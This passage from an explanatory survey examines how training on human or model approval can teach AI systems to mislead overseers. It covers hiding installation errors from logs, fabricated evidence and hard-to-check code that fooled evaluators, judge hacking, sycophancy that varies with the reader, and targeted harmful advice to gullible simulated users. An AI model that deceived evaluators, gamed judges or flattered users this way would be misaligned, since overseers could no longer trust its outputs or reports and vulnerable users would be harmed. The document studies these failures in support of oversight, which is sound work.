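The last term does not depend on what the policy reports, and the squared difference disappears only when p = q. For three policies that are each right 70 times in a hundred, the penalties are:

| What the policy reports | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.30 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, correctly | 0.17 |

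The third policy does best because it also knows which answers are doubtful. Calibration alone would not distinguish it from the second.

If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and x, the policy that always claims certainty would still receive an average penalty of 0.30, but one that honestly reports 70% would receive 0.42. A developer using that rule would be training the assistant to exaggerate.

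Even the proper scoring rule usually favours the overconfident policy on a single question. When the answer is right, "certain" gets no penalty and "70%" gets a penalty of 0.09, so the overconfident policy wins 70 comparisons out of 100. It loses overall because its penalty for each mistake is 1. The overseer can discover this without policy-level approval, since scoring each output against the truth and adding up the penalties gives the same total.

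But the scoring rule encourages honest confidence only if someone knows which answers are right. Suppose the reviewer's verdict is used instead. The reviewer accepts all 70 right answers and, because the arguments are persuasive, 25 of the 30 wrong ones, so 95 are recorded as correct. The average penalty is then 0.05 for claiming certainty and 0.11 for honestly reporting 70%, and the best possible report is 95%. The rule now rewards the assistant for accurately predicting whether the reviewer will agree. A thousand such verdicts would only measure the assistant's persuasiveness more precisely. Knowing the truth on some questions helps with others only if the assistant behaves the same way on both, and it might learn to be modest only where people can check.

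The assistant also needs a reliable estimate of when it is likely to be wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of models' internal confidence to find the least certain answers, then reworded those to sound unsure. This barely helped the raters, which were also models, tell right answers from wrong ones. Making every answer sound unsure worked about as well, because the models' confidence was a poor predictor of their mistakes.

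### The cost of removing explanations

An overseer could avoid persuasive explanations by asking for bare answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured what that would cost. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's answer that was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 saw something different with the answer:

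| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped people trust right answers and correct wrong ones. Without the explanations, accuracy would have been 24 percentage points lower. Even so, people left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

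Visual puzzles gave a different result. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. One possible reason for the difference is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but have to compare a description of a picture with the picture itself. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, is consistent with this. It found that explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and said how it bore on the verdict did not increase reliance on wrong advice, compared with giving no explanation. The study also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive in the same format.

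Zhu and colleagues likewise found that new information helped more than better presentation. Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style had mixed effects on raters, but it consistently helped to mark claims that a separate fact-checker had found doubtful. Their human test suggests that explanations add little when readers can solve the problem themselves. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them.

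The effect of showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer also depends on the judge's ability. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got only 23% right. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, because it could spot mistakes in the reasoning. But the reasoning also made it too suspicious, and its rejection of right answers rose from 9% to 44%.

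When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

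## Experiments in which training on human feedback misled evaluators

Training on approval pushes a system to win over the judge, a pressure most of those explanations lacked. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of such training when evaluators see only part of what a system did.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attempt to install a package succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, and never trying is worth 0. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. When the log contains nothing about the package, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried,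 and so values that log at −3.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value the user estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −3 |
| Tries to install it and shows any errors | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to install it and hides any errors | 2 | 3.5 |

Training on this user's ratings favours hiding errors. It would favour showing them if the user thought more than two-thirds of empty logs hid a failure.

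Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if evaluators overestimate its results more on average and also rate it higher. The other failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the evaluators' underestimates but gets worse results. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but an empty log leaves the user only 70% sure that it happened. A long, detailed log would remove the doubt but lower the value to 8, because reading it wastes the user's time. The user rates the quiet installation at 7 and the verbose one at 8, so training favours the verbose one, though the quiet one is better.

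They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures. A policy's estimated value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that training chose than for the best policy, because the chosen policy has an estimated value at least as high and a lower true value. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

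A result in an appendix to the paper bears directly on policy-level approval. If the evaluator knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly, the estimated value of every policy equals its true value. In the example, a user who knows that the assistant always tries the installation and always hides errors will read an empty log as a certain failure. The estimate for hiding errors then falls from 3.5 to its true value of 2. Such a user could work out the average from the policy alone, without the log. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions about the evaluator unrealistic, and nothing else in the paper depends on them. But the result shows that an overseer has to find out the policy itself, including what it does when unobserved.

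Developers could also try to correct the ratings for what the evaluator could not see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. But the correction cannot always work. For example, if a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, developers cannot learn from feedback on logs how much the user minds the suppression.

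### Two tasks and three training scores

The mathematics doesn't cover systems that tell people directly how things went, as an assistant does when it argues for its answer. Wen and colleagues tested that case with real evaluators, using the reading task described at the start and a programming task in which a model solves a problem by writing a Python program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

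The team trained models with 7 billion parameters, using three different scores:

- **Reading, task-specific score.** A reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on the same kind of question.
- **Reading, general score.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one.
- **Programming.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

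The team chose the seemingly crude programming score to resemble how people evaluate programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The score's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, evaluated the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who accepted any argument the model produced. Readers had the three-minute limit, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF,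 and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

### What the evaluators accepted

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general score | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reading score. With the task-specific score, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

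The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of all evaluators in the three settings, although the programming result rests on ten people and only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Evaluators didn't try less hard with the trained model, since readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Of the readers who accepted wrong answers, a larger share were completely confident when the answers came from the trained model.

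The model invented evidence for its answers both before and after training. Before training, some of this evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. After training, it fitted the answer, like the statistics about open-access journals, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. The trained model also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who found them in the passage. Its arguments became more consistent. In one case, the untrained model had started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the flaw easy to notice. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its errors were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about causation.

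The programs became harder to check. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer separate, named functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example where both models' programs were wrong, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the fault. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also avoided code that evaluators looked at first, such as a line that could read past the end of a list.

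To test whether the imperfect scores caused the misleading behaviour, the team also trained models with the ground truth as the reward and had people evaluate 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments were unconvincing, since the training had not rewarded convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This is good evidence that the cause was the imperfect scores rather than reinforcement learning alone.

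### What the reward model and the policy could not see

Wen and colleagues said that the effect was unintended and arose from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the experiment, they found two problems in its code for the reading task.

During training, the reward model received the question, the two options and the assistant's argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was true. The assistant received the passage cut to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it answered no in about 86% to 88% of cases.

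An assistant in that position can seldom work out the right answer, and the score doesn't measure whether it has, but training can still improve its argument. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained assistant gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the released pre-RLHF version chose B in 88.5% of cases.

They say that the paper never mentions these features of the set-up. That is slightly unfair, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs without including the passage, but a reader could easily miss this. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This might explain why the programs were hard to read. It less obviously explains why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests,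 since the training score required programs to pass only two easy tests.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general score. To give both models the full passages, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also had the assistant reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the passage word for word.

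| Set-up | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
| Full passages, newer model, revised prompts | 49% | 72% |
| Passages missing or cut again, newer model, revised prompts | near chance | little better than chance |

The second row shows the opposite result. Training on a score learned from human preferences made the assistant much better at the task, presumably because an answer that fits the passage is easier to defend to a judge that has the passage.

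In the third row, Chandna and colleagues again left out the text missing from the original experiment but kept their other changes. Accuracy did not fall as the training score rose, so by their definition there was still no reward hacking (raising the score at the expense of the real goal). The newer model or the revised prompts must therefore matter too, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. They did not test the model and the prompts separately, because each run with full passages took eight expensive processors about three days.

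Their definition also leaves out part of what Wen and colleagues found. If the score rises while accuracy stays at chance, the assistant may still have become more convincing without becoming more correct, which is what the original evaluators experienced. Only a human study could show whether people would have accepted more of the new assistant's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not run one, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. They question how often it happens when developers train on paid annotators' ratings in the ordinary way.

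### The original team's reply

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the version of the re-examination on the discussion site LessWrong. On intent, they described the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it. They had designed the flaws in the reward models but not the deception of people. Nobody had told the assistant to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded it for fooling a person. They argued that a training set-up does not count as deliberately eliciting misbehaviour just because its score can be exploited, since many ordinary scores can be.

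In response to questions about realism, they said that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Earlier experiments on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the passage.

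The last comparison is weaker than it looks because the judges in those experiments had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations and, in some versions, a second model arguing for the other answer. A judge without the passage or any of that help is in a much worse position than a hurried reader, who can at least look up a quotation. A commenter on the same page also objected that the original paper was not presented as a study of a model organism, and that later papers had cited it as a natural example.

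The commenter seems right about how the paper reads, and the reading results are poor evidence of what competent RLHF normally does. They are better evidence about human evaluators, who had the whole passage and still accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. The re-examination does not cast doubt on that measurement. Training the model on a score computed without the passage produced arguments that persuaded readers who had it, which suggests that the scorer and the human readers shared many weaknesses.

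### Later experiments with models as judges

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. In a test on marketplace products, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and made more true but misleading statements. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues rewarded for changing a juror's belief even cited surveillance video from a pub in a trial held no later than 1913, before such video existed.

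Two experiments from 2026 address whether the effect occurs only when information is missing, which the re-examination left open. Both used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges did not see the correct answer, but they saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they could in principle have checked every step.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model write answers, judge them and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured correctness with a check against the correct answers that played no part in training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge did not become more lenient and accuracy rose slightly. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers from the model trained on its own verdicts than they had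 before its training, so the model had not merely learned to exploit one judge's quirk.

Accuracy was so low partly because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which is 80 percentage points when 20% are right. When the model was allowed to reason, it got about 84% right, so the maximum fell to 16 points, and the judge overstated accuracy by about 9. Accuracy therefore can't be overstated by much when a capable model does easy tasks, and the danger is greatest on tasks where a model is often wrong.

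Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against judges of different strengths. The results for the smaller one, with half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps were:

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
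| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing raised accuracy by more than four percentage points on average. Rewarding correct answers improved the larger of the two models by 5.4 points. It did not clearly improve the smaller model, so the smaller model's failure to improve under the best judge proves little. Its collapse under the weaker judges is stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when correct answers earned the reward.

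In one case, the strongest judge accepted an answer that gave the wrong total for the pictures three children had drawn. The answer correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge had everything it needed to find the mistake. Seeing all the material therefore does not protect a judge that fails to check it, although a stronger judge limits the damage.

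A judge needs the document to evaluate answers to questions about it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge with the right source text found 92% of the marked errors in a set of answers, and adding two to ten irrelevant documents lowered that figure by only 2 to 5 points. The reward model for the reading task had no source text.

### What an approval rate can hide

None of these experiments tests policy-level approval directly, but an approval rate over 250 questions is already a judgment about a policy. A developer who used that rate to compare the models before and after RLHF would have preferred the RLHF-trained model in all three settings, even though its answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

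Using more questions would not have helped, because averaging over a larger sample does not remove the evaluators' shared tendency to believe a well-made argument. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they knew the right answers.

An overseer of whole policies can do more than average the verdicts, though. The assistant that gave the same letter 98% of the time supported each answer with an argument that made it look considered, and nobody could notice the habit from one answer. Anyone who read a list of the chosen letters would have seen it at once, even without knowing any of the correct answers, as long as the correct options were split fairly evenly between A and B. Chandna and colleagues discovered the shortened passages by investigating this habit.

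The appendix result from Lang and colleagues also shows how an overseer should use such a discovery. If the assistant will argue for B whatever the passage contains, its choice of B is no evidence that B is right. A reviewer who knows this should start from even odds and count only what they can confirm in the passage. An assistant trained to pass a check on which letters it argues for could learn to alternate between them and still be right half the time.

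The overseer would learn more by checking how much of the passage the assistant had been given to read. If the assistant has usually seen too little to answer the question, the overseer should give it low approval as a policy, however good its arguments are. The training code's settings contained this information, and the assistant's persuasive skill could not affect it there.

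## Flattery, and what comparing answers across readers reveals

Nobody could have noticed the assistant's habit of choosing B by reading a single answer. Flattery is also hard to see in one answer, but it can show up when you compare the answers different readers get to the same question.

Suppose a reader asks the reviewing assistant about the passage on open-access journals and mentions that she expects the redirected funds to bring publishers more money. The assistant agrees with her, which may be its honest reading of the passage. Then a second reader asks the same question but says he expects better publications, and the assistant agrees with him too. Only one of the two options is correct, so anyone who compares the replies can tell that one of them is wrong, even without having read the passage.

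Unlike a fabricated statistic, which can mislead any reader, sycophancy depends on who is reading. Suppose an honest assistant would agree with a given reader half the time, and a flatterer always would. The flatterer is then only twice as likely as the honest assistant to give a single agreeable answer. But if two readers with opposing views ask the same question, and an honest assistant would tell both that they are right only 5% of the time, the flatterer is twenty times as likely to do so. The overseer can make this comparison without the ground truth or the whole policy, but someone has to arrange for the second reader to ask.

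A reader's opinion can be evidence, so an assistant that changes its answer to match isn't always flattering the reader. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of an answer, and readers who volunteer an opinion are right 70% of the time. If a reader prefers the other answer, the assistant's confidence should drop to 39%, and it should switch. If it had started at 95%, its confidence should drop only to 89%, and it should keep its answer. Reversals are most suspicious when the assistant had good grounds for confidence or the reader has no special knowledge. An assistant may also explain the same conclusion differently to a child and an economist, so a difference in wording alone is weak evidence of flattery.

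### The early evidence

The standard evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants that developers have long since replaced, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants' comments on the same argument, poem or mathematics solution were more positive when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

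The assistants also deferred to users on factual questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence.

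To find out whether human ratings could be responsible for sycophancy, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had chosen the better one. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although people also preferred truthful answers. Some kinds of sycophancy rose while Claude 2 was trained on such choices through reinforcement learning, but some were already present at the start. When the team used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy fell.

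A further test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a well-written answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the false answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People judging the answers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes look more like the effect of a persuasive explanation than of flattery.

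### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimising a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. It uses the same reweighting as the opening example of three outputs, but writes the factor as e^(βr), where r is an answer's reward and β, the strength of optimisation, replaces 1/λ. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Roughly, agreeing answers must be overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones.

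In the simplest case, half of the untrained model's answers agree with the user's false belief, and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. Agreeing answers then have a weight of e^β and correcting ones a weight of 1, so the share of answers that agree becomes e^β/(1 + e^β). The first row of the table shows this share, and each of the other two rows changes one assumption.

| Answers before training | Share agreeing at β = 1 | Share agreeing at β = 3 |
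|---|---|---|
| Half agree, and agreement earns 1 extra | 73% | 95% |
| Only 1% agree, and agreement earns 1 extra | 3% | 17% |
| Half agree; corrections earn 1, while agreement usually earns 0 but one time in a hundred earns 3 | 30% | 80% |

The second row shows why a model that seldom agrees with falsehoods before training is fairly safe. In the third row, as with the three outputs, gentle training helps but strong training does harm. This happens because the reward favours correction on average but gives a few agreeing answers extremely high scores. A developer who tested the reward only on typical answers, or stopped testing after the early rounds of training, could miss the harm.

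Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, adding candidates increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. The average over all questions could therefore stay flat while sycophancy grew on about a third of them.

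It is less clear that raters like flattery in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. In that collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 36% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 25%, and the rest were tied. The preference for agreeable answers was weaker in the other two collections, and often strongest where the user was right. On mistaken moral claims, votes from an open website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while a collection designed to represent varied values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

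This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. The danger remains, though, because strong optimisation can make a small bias matter. In the simplest case above, a bonus of 0.1 at β = 30 has the same effect as a bonus of 1 at β = 3.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, and prove that the resulting policy is the closest one to ordinary RLHF that meets this condition. In the simplest case, the penalty equals the one extra unit of reward that agreement had earned, and the share of agreeing answers returns to 50%, its level before training. They did not test the penalty by training a model with it.

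The penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false and detecting when an answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that detection is difficult, because an answer can imply agreement through its framing, and that training may favor answers that the detector misclassifies.

Even a small detector error rate can defeat the penalty. Suppose the detector misses 5% of agreeing answers, and β is 3. The missed answers keep their extra unit of reward, so training makes them much more common. The true share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 66%, but the share the detector catches falls from 47.5% to 32%, so the penalty would appear to the developer to be working. The disguised agreement is again embedded persuasion, now aimed at the detector as well as the reader.

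### Harm to a few users

An overseer who judges a policy from a sample needs the sample to include the readers the policy treats badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed that such readers may be rare. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about personal problems, and some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model saw notes about each user from earlier conversations.

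Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from notes about each user and gave harmful advice only to them. In one example, a chef called Mateo had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, and two versions of him sent the model the same message. The model advised the Mateo whose notes described him as independent to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

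Earlier, the reviewer checked plan C by drawing fifty passages at random. Only 2% of this model's users are vulnerable, so fifty random conversations would include none of them 36% of the time. About 150 conversations would give a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only one user in 10,000 were vulnerable, the reviewer would need about 30,000 for the same chance. A high average rating wouldn't help, since the model treats the other 98% of users properly and the vulnerable users are pleased with it.

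Comparing the answers given to the two Mateos reveals the problem, but only a tester who thinks to vary the reader's gullibility would make that comparison. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training, which the developer has and an outside tester usually doesn't.

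They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In a booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success after the booking system failed, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. The users were simulated, with weaknesses the team had chosen, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it happens with real people.

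### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

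Before the release, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

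The user trial compared two whole policies, the new model and the old one. But each person judged only the answers they received, so everyone who enjoyed being flattered counted in the new model's favour. A test in which two people with opposite views asked the same question could have detected the flattery with far fewer users.

Experiments suggest that users are poor judges of flattering answers. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers higher in quality and trusted the model more.

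### Newer models and better comparisons

Researchers have since built tests that compare answers across readers. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT* that it is hard to judge from a single query whether a model affirms people too readily. They took 1,591 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these posters not to be in the wrong, and the researchers had a model rewrite each post from the other party's point of view. On average, the 11 models tested told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

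However, the two accounts do not contain quite the same information. In one pair, a teenager complains that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. Each narrator chooses what to mention, so a model that believes what it reads might clear both of blame. That would still be a fault in an adviser, but it is closer to ignoring how each narrator selected the facts than to flattery.

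Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the same kind of test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through both its public chat website and the API that developers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 43% of cases on the website and 82.3% through the API. But on the study's wider set of measures, which included softened criticism and emotional validation, the websites were generally more sycophantic. The websites may add instructions and other features, so an overseer who tests a model through one route can't assume the results hold for the other.

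A test that varies only the reader's stated opinion can also miss flattery of readers whose opinions the model guesses. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same short news items on US policy. They varied whether the model saw a description of the reader's political group, a statement of the reader's opinion, or both. Model judges scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table shows the gap between responses to left-wing and right-wing readers for two of the models.

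| Model | Gap when only the reader's group varied | Gap when only the stated opinion varied |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi-K2.5 leaned slightly against the reader's stated opinion, so a test that varied only opinions would have made it look independent, but it was among the models most affected by descriptions of the reader's group. All 13 models shifted their answers when they saw only the group, and models that responded more to stated opinions tended to respond less to group descriptions. Some tailoring may have been reasonable, since these questions have no single right answer and the instructions mentioned that the analysis was for this particular reader, but a reader who never stated an opinion would have little reason to suspect it.

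Giving models facts about the reader also affected their answers to plainly mistaken claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages to suit invented users and placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each. The profile made all 14 models tested more likely to agree when they should not have. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause.

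An overseer can also vary how hard the reader pushes. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model played a user who was sure of a false claim and kept arguing for it for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the tested model's last reply. The table shows how often four recent models ended up asserting the false claim or, in a separate set of conversations, a stereotype.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
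|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include cases, 2% to 8% of the total, in which the model did not give the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the first column suggests that fewer turns are often enough.

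Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model gave way to the user and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of them, the reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed and left the correction out. An overseer who could read that reasoning would not need to compare answers across readers to detect the flattery.

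According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic reported an average sycophancy score of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5, on an automated scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Both scores are low, but an average can't show whether the remaining sycophancy affects all readers slightly or is concentrated on a few kinds of reader.

### Flattering the overseer

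All these comparisons detect only answers that change with the reader, so they miss a policy that flatters one person and gives everyone else those same answers.

Suppose one reviewer decides which policy to approve, and has an opinion on each of 100 questions with two possible answers. The reviewer is right on 80 of them and approves any answer that matches their opinion. One policy answers correctly 95% of the time, whatever the reviewer thinks. Another has learned the reviewer's opinions and gives them to every reader. A third agrees with whoever is asking.

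| Policy | Answers the reviewer approves | Right answers | Answers that change with the reader's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 77% | 95% | None |
| Repeats the reviewer's opinions to everyone | 100% | 80% | None |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | 100% | 80% with this reviewer | All |

Comparing answers across readers reveals the third policy but doesn't distinguish the first two, and the reviewer approves more of the worse of those two. The reviewer might sincerely reject a policy described as "always agree with me", but when they read the answers, the 20 wrong ones seem just as right as the other 80.

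A fixed standpoint makes this kind of flattery easier because the opinions to match stay the same. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users, since a model generally has no information about the person who will rate it. A single known overseer doesn't have that protection. The policy doesn't need a description of the overseer either, because training on the overseer's verdicts can teach it which opinions to match.

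Shapira and colleagues describe a related effect, self-agreement, in which raters may favour an answer because it matches their own belief rather than because it pleases the user. They expect more sycophancy when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, though they have not tested this. Using separate raters breaks the link between the user's beliefs and the ratings, but if those raters share a misconception, training can still teach it to the model, which will then repeat it to everyone.

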